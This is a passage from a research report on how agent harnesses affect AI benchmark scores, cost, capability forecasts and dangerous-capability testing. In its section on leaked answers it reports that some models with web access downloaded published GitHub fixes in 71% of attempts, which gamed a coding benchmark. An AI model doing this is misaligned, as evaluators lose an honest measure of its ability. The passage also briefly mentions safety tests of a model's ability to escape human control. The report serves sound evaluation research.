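| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The revised version helped a great deal when the context window was small, but made no difference when it was large. A window of 20,480 tokens is very small for this work, since Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 16,600 tokens. Three other models also solved more tasks with the revised version in the small window, without further tuning.

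Lewis ran each version only once per task, and the gain in the small window was not statistically significant in a stricter test that compared whole software projects. The gain was significant in that test on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the number of tasks solved rose from 31 to 72 of 316. The experiment can't show which part of the package helped most, but it suggests that studies of harnesses disagree because a harness adds a lot only when it removes the main obstacle to a task.

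### Cost

A harness can raise a score by using more computation, so reports of a score should include how much computation it used. In Lewis's comparison with a small context window, the revised version processed 80.7 million prompt tokens and the original 37.8 million, mainly because the original had to stop when its window filled up. The extra ability is real, but the comparison doesn't show that the revised version makes better use of the same computation.

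A useful measure is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Suppose one harness solves 50 of 100 tasks for $100 and another solves 60 for $300. The first costs $2 per solved task and the second costs $5. The ten extra solutions cost $20 each, which may be worth paying to fix a security flaw but not a typo.

Vats and Golev report that, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1,147,740 versus 28,142). But Goose's count probably leaves out much of its input, because it works out at only about 750 tokens per turn. A harness normally has to resend its instructions and the conversation every time it calls the model, and in Liu and Han's tests, the instructions and tool descriptions alone took 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately minimal. Vats and Golev name differences in accounting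 as one likely cause of the gap.

Even a real 40-fold difference in tokens would not necessarily mean a 40-fold difference in price. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and a harness mostly resends such text. The discounted price was 29% of the normal price for one of Liu and Han's models and 3% for another.

Liu and Han calculated costs from each provider's prices and found smaller differences, which depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest, and with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. A solved task with that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

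A better harness can cost more or less to run, depending on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching GPT-5.4 from the minimal to the full harness raised its score by 8.5 points and cut the cost from $34 to $23. For GLM-5.1, the same switch added 13 points but raised the cost from $13 to $21.

Cost comparisons also need to keep the model fixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that one system for using websites cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, though their scores were only two points apart. The systems used different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the harness may not account for most of the difference in cost.

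### Overfitting and leaked answers

A harness can also raise a score without adding any useful ability. Developers often try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 5.6 points above its true level, and that advantage will disappear on new tasks. Epoch AI warns that this can happen when testers customise the harness for each model.

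Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and testing it on another guards against overfitting. Lewis fixed the settings before the reported tests, but had developed them partly on tasks from the same benchmarks. Three other models also improved, so a lucky fit to one model is unlikely. But all four models attempted the same 169 tasks, so new tasks would be a better check.

Some harnesses contain answers to the benchmark's questions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the official harness for one customer-service benchmark included real test questions among its examples. They discovered this only after paying to run the tests, and they discarded the results.

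A harness with web access can let the model look up answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access. The original score would have measured whether the system could find a published fix, not whether it could repair a fault that nobody had fixed yet.

Errors can also lower scores. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, agents on one benchmark received conflicting instructions for when they couldn't find the information: the benchmark's were to leave the answer blank, and the harness's were to return an answer and mark it as a failure. Some models then gave an explanation where only a blank would be scored as correct. Reading the logs is often the only way to discover such problems.

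### Harness cards

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score should come with a short description of the harness, called a harness card. Their template has seven parts:

| Part | What to disclose | Example from their full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, internet access, limits on time and steps | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
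| Tools | Available tools, their descriptions and error messages | Only relevant tools, with short descriptions |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Rules for retrying, delegating and stopping | Three tries, return to any of the last three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and other records | Full logs |
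| Verification | Tests and other checks on output | Self-checks, output validation, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The card would help readers spot unfair comparisons. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by 12 features of their source code, points out that some agents rely on the user to direct them to the right part of the project, so the model doesn't have to find it. Their scores aren't comparable with those of agents that have to search for themselves.

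The template should also include several details that the other studies show to be important: the harness version, the company hosting the model, the cost, the number of runs, and the tasks the developers used to tune the harness. Developers of popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. In the same research, 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement in score with a fixed model, but nearly doubled token use.

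Even a complete card can't show which feature caused a difference. Zhang and colleagues' improved harness changed the memory, tools, error messages and retry rules at once, so finding out which change helped would require a test that changes one feature at a time.

### When a separate measurement is valid

A score for a whole system is valid if the report identifies the system and its budget, the tasks are new to the system, and there are enough runs. Its validity doesn't depend on how much of the success came from the model.

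Measuring the harness's own contribution requires running the same models in each harness on the same tasks. Scores also have to differ more between harnesses than between two runs of the same harness. Small tests rarely meet this standard. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

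A single figure for the harness's contribution also makes sense only if the interaction between harness and model is small. In Bjarnason and colleagues' grid, switching from R2E-Gym to nano-agent raised Devstral-2's score by 28.6 points and lowered DeepSWE-preview's by 3. The average gain of 12.8 points would mislead anyone who used either model. When the interaction is this large, testers should publish the score of every combination instead of a single figure.

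## Forecasting what systems will be able to do

A controlled test can show what a harness adds to a model today, but companies and governments also need to know what systems may do next year. Many forecasts start from training compute, because developers have steadily used more of it and models trained with more compute generally score higher. A better harness can raise a score without extra training compute, so a forecast based on compute alone leaves out some of the progress.

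### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put both kinds of progress on one scale. They looked at "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model's performance after its initial training, and asked how much more training compute would have had the same effect. The answer is the compute-equivalent gain, which they define in four steps:

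1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score with the enhancement, at the same training compute.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score by as much as five times the training compute would have.

The third step is the difficult one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they looked for published cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and submitted the one a trained verifier rated highest. It beat a version with 175 billion weights and no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than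 26-fold.

Another method uses a scaling curve, which relates scores to training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a gain of

10^(Δ/b)

For example, one research team improved a maths verifier by having people check every step of the training solutions, not only the final answers. This raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, using a model trained with about 200 times as much compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. A 200-fold increase is 2.3 tenfold increases, so b, the number of points added by each tenfold increase, is 20 / 2.3, or 8.7. The gain from the better verifier is therefore 10^(8/8.7), equivalent to about 8 times as much training compute.

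Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with its costs.

| Kind | Example | Gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on school maths | None | 10 times |
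| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that tries, tests and revises many solutions | Over 10 on short programs | None | 80 times |
| Choosing solutions | A verifier that rates 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on varied tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But some enhancements made each use much more expensive, and the estimates exclude the cost of human labour.

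Some of these gains come partly or wholly from changes to the model. Under this report's definition, a fine-tuned model is a different model, so the example in the last row improves the model, and Toolformer combines a changed model with new tools. Only the prompting and scaffolding examples leave the weights unchanged.

### Why these gains are hard to use in a forecast

Multiplying the gains from two enhancements can overstate their combined effect, because both may correct the same mistakes. A verifier with a gain of 26 and a prompt with a gain of 9 may therefore have a combined gain of less than 234. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, and that a calculator and a checker each add 20 points when used alone. Each tool then matches a 100-fold increase in compute, so its gain is 100. Multiplying the two gains gives 10,000, which would require 40 points. If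 both tools mostly catch the same arithmetic errors and together add only 25 points, their combined gain is about 316.

The gains from such a series of changes can be uneven, as they were for AlphaCode, the predecessor of AlphaCode 2. Its developers made six changes in sequence to a model with a billion weights, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two changes to the fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain. The last change, grouping similar programs before choosing which to submit, added nothing at that point, though it might have helped if it had come first. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as enhancements accumulate, but they didn't have enough data to estimate how quickly.

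Gains also differ by task. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though a translation system was one of its tools. For step-by-step prompting, Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate with newer models and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the formula gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. Most of these datasets required less calculation than the original ones. The first estimate also relied on PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member was trained too little for its size. The largest model's extra compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made the gain from prompting look larger.

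The formula is very sensitive to b, the number of points that tenfold compute adds. For LATS on a set of factual questions, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of about 400 from a rise of 39 points and a b of 15, and called the result very uncertain. With a b of 20 the gain would be about 90, and with a b of 10 about 8,000. Near a benchmark's ceiling, b approaches zero. If a harness raises a score from 96% to 99% where tenfold compute would add half a point, the formula gives a gain of a million, more because of the benchmark's ceiling than because of the harness. A language model with no tools can't run a chemistry experiment at any size, so b is zero for that task too, and an agent that can do it has no meaningful compute-equivalent gain.

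The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning part of ordinary training, so a current model's score already includes some of the gain from the old prompt, and multiplying by 9 would count that part twice. An up-to-date estimate would need several models from one family, trained with known amounts of compute and tested with and without the harness. But companies often keep their training compute secret, and recent studies of harnesses tend to report gains in percentage points.

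### Predicting a combination nobody has tested

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, compare harnesses with models directly, without using training compute. They adapt item response theory, a method from exam design that gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty. In their version, the model and the harness have separate abilities, M and H, and a task has difficulty D. The probability of success is

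1 / (1 + e^−(M + H − D))

When M + H equals D, the system has a 50% chance.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a fitted ability of 2.61, and the fitted values for the harnesses Terminus 2 and ForgeCode are −0.49 and 0.77. On a task of average difficulty from SWE-bench Pro (difficulty 0.41), the formula predicts an 85% chance of success with Terminus 2 and 95% with ForgeCode. On an average task from GSO, a benchmark about making software run faster (difficulty 2.91), it predicts 31% and 62%. Switching from Terminus 2 to ForgeCode therefore adds 10 points on the easier task and about 30 on the harder one.

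The two harnesses differ by 1.26 on this scale, while replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 adds 0.73. If the fitted values are right, changing the harness helps more than that model upgrade.

Ge and colleagues used public records of which tasks each system had solved on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. To test forecasts for new combinations of model and harness, they hid the results of some pairs but kept other results for each model and each harness in those pairs. They could do this only on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, because each of the other two benchmarks used a single harness for all models.

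Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on the task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Separate model and harness abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary item response model that had the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

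The forecasts come close to the best this type of model could do. But most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since the first row uses no information about the system. The measure also evaluates ranking, so a high value doesn't guarantee that systems succeed 70% of the time when the forecast is 70%.

The method can't make predictions for a new model or a new harness, which is what a forecaster most often wants to know about. It also excludes systems with several models. For entirely new benchmarks, with task difficulty predicted from task descriptions, accuracy fell to about 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appeared only once in the data. When a harness has run with only one model, the data can't reliably separate its effect from the model's.

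For a known model in a known harness, a short test may be almost as convenient as a forecast. Ge and colleagues found that their forecast of a new model-harness pair's ability was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, having the forecast made little difference.

### What an interaction does to the forecast

Adding M and H assumes that a good harness helps every model by the same amount on the ability scale. The grid of Bjarnason and colleagues from the previous section shows how wrong a forecast can be when this is false. Devstral-2 scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym, while DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in nano-agent. A forecaster who knew only these three scores, and assumed nano-agent would also lower Devstral-2's score by 3 points, would predict about 32% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, but it actually scored 63.5%.

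The interaction was much smaller in Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three grid, and there the same calculation is never off by more than 7.5 points. An additive forecast can therefore be useful for some groups of models and harnesses and badly wrong for others, and its accuracy in one group is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another.

The high accuracy that Ge and colleagues report is only weak evidence that model and harness abilities add up. When they replaced the sum with the larger or the smaller of the two abilities, accuracy on hidden results from SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937, so this test can barely distinguish between very different theories of how models and harnesses combine. They warn that the additive assumption may fail as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026)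 describes Corral, a test that provides the kind of data needed to check this assumption by varying the model and the harness independently on the same tasks.

### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

A forecast also depends on whether harnesses will keep adding as much to a model's capabilities as they do now. There is good reason to expect them to add less, because step-by-step reasoning, which used to be prompted, is now trained into the weights, and other functions may follow. *WHALE* (2026) both searches for better harnesses and trains the weights, so improvements can come from either.

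Simple harnesses also do well with strong models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 69.7% of Terminal-Bench 2 in a harness whose only tool ran commands. It solved 71.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and 47.2% in OpenCode. Liu and Han found almost no difference on average between Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for harnesses isn't disappearing. They point out that Anthropic redesigned components of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than simply removing them. This shows that the developers still found harness work worthwhile, but not how much it added to scores, since a company might rebuild a harness to save money or give users more control.

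Zhang and colleagues also cite automated harness search as producing "double-digit" gains on top of frontier models. Lin and colleagues' own figures are a little lower, with a gain of 7.3 points for GPT-5.4. Their only gain above 10 points came in tests with other models, including small, cheap ones.

### Automated harness search

In automated search, an AI agent takes over improving the harness while the model being tested stays the same. The agent proposes a new version, runs it on a set of tasks, studies the failures and tries again. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the agent can read the code, scores and logs of every earlier version before it writes the next. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 76.4% for this method on Terminal-Bench 2 but give no starting score to compare it with.

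Lin and colleagues' method keeps each part of the harness in a separate file. One agent summarises why attempts failed, and another edits the files and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. In the next round, the method checks the predictions and reverses edits that didn't work. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. The improvement came from changes to the tools, the memory and the code that manages each run. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score.

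However, the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks, so the new harness may be partly overfitted to them. Choosing the best of ten rounds also favors lucky scores, which could account for some of the 7.3 points.

When Lin and colleagues moved the finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original harness, a difference of two tasks in 500. It also used 12% fewer tokens, which is useful but isn't a new ability. The harness raised the scores of three other models by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but those tests used the original 89 tasks, so they don't show that it works on other tasks.

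In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a search does better than spending the same budget on more attempts. They used a version of Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and a budget of five attempts per task. When the system could use the benchmark's tests, five independent attempts in the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, on average, compared with 79.0% for five attempts with a changing harness. Without the tests, the final harness scored 67.4% and the original scored 68.2%, while choosing among five independent attempts scored 72.3%.

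This comparison is a little unfair to harness search if the harness helps with new tasks, because a company pays for the search once and can reuse the harness, but pays for repeated attempts on every task. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose a version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search. Thirty-four tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. The search was also shorter than Lin and colleagues' and left out a component that looks for ideas in public sources. It is still the more relevant test for forecasting performance on new work.

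Results were very different on ARC-AGI-3. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its memory, skills and tools while it played each of the 25 public games. It averaged 77.5%, up from 43.3% with a fixed harness and the same limit of 2,000 actions. Revising only the memory gave 59.3%. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1% to 38.2% in the same experiment. The tools the models wrote included programs to compare successive images and to track routes through a game.

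In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report gains on new tasks. They asked each of nine models to improve a harness for one fixed model, using 160 practice tasks, and tested the result on 448 others. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the fixed model's overall score from 29.7 to 46.3. The gain was 32.8 points on search tasks, 11.0 on general agent tasks and only 3.2 on office work.

These gains probably overstate what harness search would add to typical work. Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses had scored higher, because they wanted to measure skill at building harnesses. The starting harness was also very basic, with one tool for running commands and another for submitting an answer. A harness built by people scored 47.5, slightly more than the best automated one. The search therefore mostly caught up with existing engineering, though much faster than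 people usually could.

| Test | Before | After | Did the search use the tasks that it was scored on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7 | 77.0 | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 75.2 | 75.6 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | Yes, by design: the harness adapts to each game |
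| Huang and colleagues, mixed agent tasks | 29.7 | 46.3 | No, but they chose tasks that respond to harnesses |

### Judging the evidence on shrinking gains

As models improve, harnesses will add fewer percentage points on almost any fixed benchmark, even if they stay just as useful. In Ge and colleagues' formula, a harness advantage of 1.26 raises a 50% chance of success to 78%, a gain of 28 points. The same advantage adds 7 points for a better model that already has a 90% chance, and 2 points for one with a 97% chance. A falling gain in percentage points may therefore reflect only the benchmark's ceiling.

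A fair test would use the same two harnesses with several generations of models, on tasks hard enough that no model scores near 100%. None of these search experiments does this. Comparisons between stronger and weaker models give mixed results. Lin and colleagues' harness helped most with models that had more room to improve, which fits the view that gains from a harness shrink as models get better. On ARC-AGI-3, the stronger model gained twice as many points as the weaker one, but each model revised its own harness, so the stronger one may have built better tools. Davidson and colleagues also found that larger models often benefited more from enhancements.

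Most plausibly, particular harness gains disappear as models improve, while new ones appear on harder tasks. A harness adds little to GPT-5.4 on command-line tasks, where one general tool is enough for most of what the model can solve. It adds a lot in long, unfamiliar games, where the system has to keep track of what it has learned. If later models handle those games without help, the gains may move to longer projects. This judgement is based on a handful of short studies, and the next harness gain may not be as large as the last.

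### What trend lines assume about the harness

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tests models as agents, so every horizon describes a model together with its harness. Extrapolating the trend in time horizons assumes that any improvement in harnesses that contributed to it will continue at the same rate.

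Suppose horizons grow 16-fold in two years, doubling every six months. If better harnesses account for a factor of 2, the models account for the remaining factor of 8, which is a doubling every eight months. If harness progress then stops and models keep improving at the same rate, horizons will grow 8-fold over the next two years, half of what the trend line predicts.

Keeping the harness fixed would remove this problem, but new models may work badly in an old harness, as when ARC Prize's official harness deleted the private reasoning that OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. The line would then understate what the best systems can do. If testers instead give each model the best harness available, the line describes leading systems well but can't show how much of the progress came from the models.

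Changing the harness partway through a series of scores is worse if the chart doesn't mark the change. For example, anyone who drew a trend line through the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 scores in ARC Prize's results table would mistake a change of harness for model progress.

Ge and colleagues' formula suggests how to include harnesses in a forecast of time horizons. They cite research which found that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need for it. If so, and if model and harness abilities really add up, a better harness multiplies the horizon by the same factor for every model. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the whole line moves up without becoming steeper. The harness brings each future level forward by

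doubling time × log₂(the factor by which the horizon grows)

If the time horizon of systems doubles every six months, a harness that quadruples it puts them a year ahead of the trend. The trend itself would steepen only if harnesses kept improving.

### Moving one domain ahead of the rest

System engineering can bring an ability forward in one domain without speeding up general model progress. For example, a forecast based on general models like GPT-4 would have missed AlphaGeometry's olympiad results. Building AlphaGeometry, however, took a large research project rather than quick work on a harness.

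Results on ARC-AGI-3 give a rough idea of how much a harness can add when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3% in VISTA, a harness that revises its own memory, and 77.5% when the harness could also revise its skills and tools. Wang and colleagues note that VISTA's developers reported 100% on the same games with the later Claude Opus 5, without the extra harness work. That work therefore closed nearly half the gap to the newer model's score, though the two tests may have used different budgets.

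Compute-equivalent gains can also be expressed as a lead in time. If the training compute of leading models grows fourfold each year, a fivefold gain is a lead of about 14 months and a twentyfold gain is a lead of about 26 months. Better training methods would shorten both leads, because they let models improve faster than compute alone implies. Each lead applies only to the tasks on which the gain was measured.

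A single forecast for "AI" can therefore be too slow for one kind of work and too fast for another. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best automated harness raised scores on search tasks by ten times as many points as on office tasks. Abilities are most likely to arrive ahead of the general trend in domains where software can easily check the results, so forecasters should look there first.

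## Testing for dangerous abilities: the model or the system

The results of hacking are easy to check, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can hack and whether it can help people make biological or chemical weapons. While a test of a coding assistant shows what one product does, a safety test has to show the most that anyone could realistically get from the model, including in systems that nobody has built yet.

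*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of testing upstream. Traditional safety engineering is mostly downstream: it assesses a finished product in the place where people will use it. The same humanoid robot, for example, poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory. Some standards let a manufacturer assess a part without knowing where it will go, but this is hard even for an electric motor, which might drive every wheel of a car or only the rear ones. The assessment has to cover every such arrangement, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

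Testing downstream systems can't replace testing the underlying model, because people who build systems for deliberate misuse don't submit them for inspection. In those cases, the developer's test of the model may be the only test done.

### From a score to an upper limit

A tester starts with an observation, such as "in our harness, the model could do tasks that take an expert two hours". The conclusion the tester wants is that no realistic system built on this model will reach some dangerous level, say 40 hours. Getting from one to the other takes three assumptions about what the test left out:

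highest realistic level = measured level × E × B × L

E is the improvement that a more skilful team could get with today's tools. B is the improvement from letting the model use more tokens. L is the improvement from tools and harnesses that appear while the model is still in use.

Suppose that E is 1.5, L is 2, and the tester assumes that more tokens wouldn't help, so B is 1. The highest realistic level is then 6 hours, far below the 40-hour line. If B is really 7, the level is 42 hours, and the model is over the line. Multiplying the factors can overstate the total when two improvements correct the same mistakes, but overstating is the safer error when testing for dangerous abilities. Multiplying can also understate the total, for example when a new tool is useful only to a system with plenty of tokens.

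The measured level is uncertain too. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Even a 2% success rate gives an attacker with 100 independent tries an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can also concentrate their spending. If each run costs $10, a tester with $20,000 can try each of 100 tasks 20 times. An attacker who cares about only one of those tasks can try it 2,000 times for the same money.

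### How much the token budget matters

The value of 7 for B comes from real tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published two studies on the effects of giving agents more tokens.

The first, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reports tests run with the security company Irregular in early 2026. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older models tended to get stuck early, so larger budgets mostly raised costs without improving results. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

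AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the leading models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one other recent model.

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a lower limit would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that these models couldn't carry out the attack.

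More tokens don't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for every kind of software task.

The harness also matters here. AISI gave models a compaction tool so that they could use 50 million tokens. A large token budget may help little if the harness loses track of earlier work. AISI says it can't determine how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model, although newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness.

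Small token budgets can also distort forecasts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete within 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to just over three. A company that extrapolates from small-budget tests will therefore expect its models to reach the next danger level later than they actually will.

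AISI recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the whole curve of score against budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound. Irregular suggests the budget with the lowest cost per success as another guide. That suits a customer who wants cheap results, but it is a poor stopping point for a safety test because an attacker may be willing to pay far more for one success on a hard target.

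A large organisation can afford to run the tests. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. The total rises quickly when there are many tasks and each is run repeatedly, but attackers can also afford single runs.

### Leaving a safety margin

Later improvements can raise a model's abilities, so Davidson and colleagues recommend treating every test result as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. With this buffer, the developer restricts the model at a level of ability below the one that would be dangerous.

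Their example is a rule Anthropic published in 2023. Under this rule, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it met a danger threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

The formula that Ge and colleagues use to predict success gives a rough idea of how much room a 10% pass mark leaves. Under that formula, raising a success rate from 10% to 50% takes an increase of 2.2 in ability. Their fitted values for two coding harnesses, Terminus 2 and ForgeCode, differed by 1.26. A system at the 10% mark would therefore stay below 50% after one harness improvement of that size, but not after two.

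The margin should be kept for future progress, but a low token budget in testing could use up nearly all of it. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase of 2.1 on the same scale. Under the 10% rule, the model would fail the task with the smaller budget and easily pass it with the larger one.

A margin wide enough to cover every imaginable harness will put almost any capable model over the threshold, and the test will no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller margin if they monitored how customers used the model and blocked risky uses. That can work for a model behind an API, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor the copies or take them back.

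### What the rules ask testers to do

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers may choose another way to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code formally covers the model, but several of its provisions also concern the system.

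| Subject | Operative words | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who the chapter applies to | "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems" | Model |
| Levels of risk | "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Model |
| How to elicit abilities | "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)" | Model in a realistic system |
| Possible sources of risk | "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | Several models or systems |
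| Reasons to update the assessment | "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" | Model and what surrounds it |

The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and they must test the model in the way people are likely to use it. The second standard covers systems the developer is planning. It also covers known systems built around similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use. It doesn't cover systems the developer doesn't know about.

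The first standard depends on who the developer has in mind. At $10 a run, a hobbyist with $200 can afford 20 runs, and a criminal group with $1 million can afford 100,000. The same model could pass a test run on the hobbyist's budget and fail one run on the group's.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, but developers have to justify their choice to the EU's AI Office. Testers need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs that lower the scores. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests, but outside developers may spend many months improving a harness after the model comes out.

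The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight AI companies' reported testing methods with the Code's standards for elicitation. These methods include using flexible token limits in hacking tests and reporting results over five attempts in weapons-related tests. A published score is hard to interpret without such details.

The companies' own safety policies also centre on the model. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it covered set thresholds for dangerous abilities and committed the company to "model evaluations" to check whether a model was nearing them.

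Early frameworks from the three largest developers follow this pattern. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, as McDermid and colleagues quote them, are "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation". Under its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tested models before release for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks and a model's ability to escape human control. Anthropic's 2023 rule, with its 10% pass mark, was based on the number of tasks a model could do. None of the three definitions included the harness, which affected the result only through the tester's choice of how to run the model. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

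METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual models, looking at the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This makes sense for agents that a company runs on its own computers, because the danger depends on what the agents can access and who monitors them.

### Systems built after release

Testing a model before release can't cover harnesses that appear later. The tester has to guess how much they will add to the model's abilities, and experimental results so far vary widely. Changing the harness made little difference on average in Liu and Han's coding tests, but it raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. A safety margin based on the first result would have been much too small for the second.

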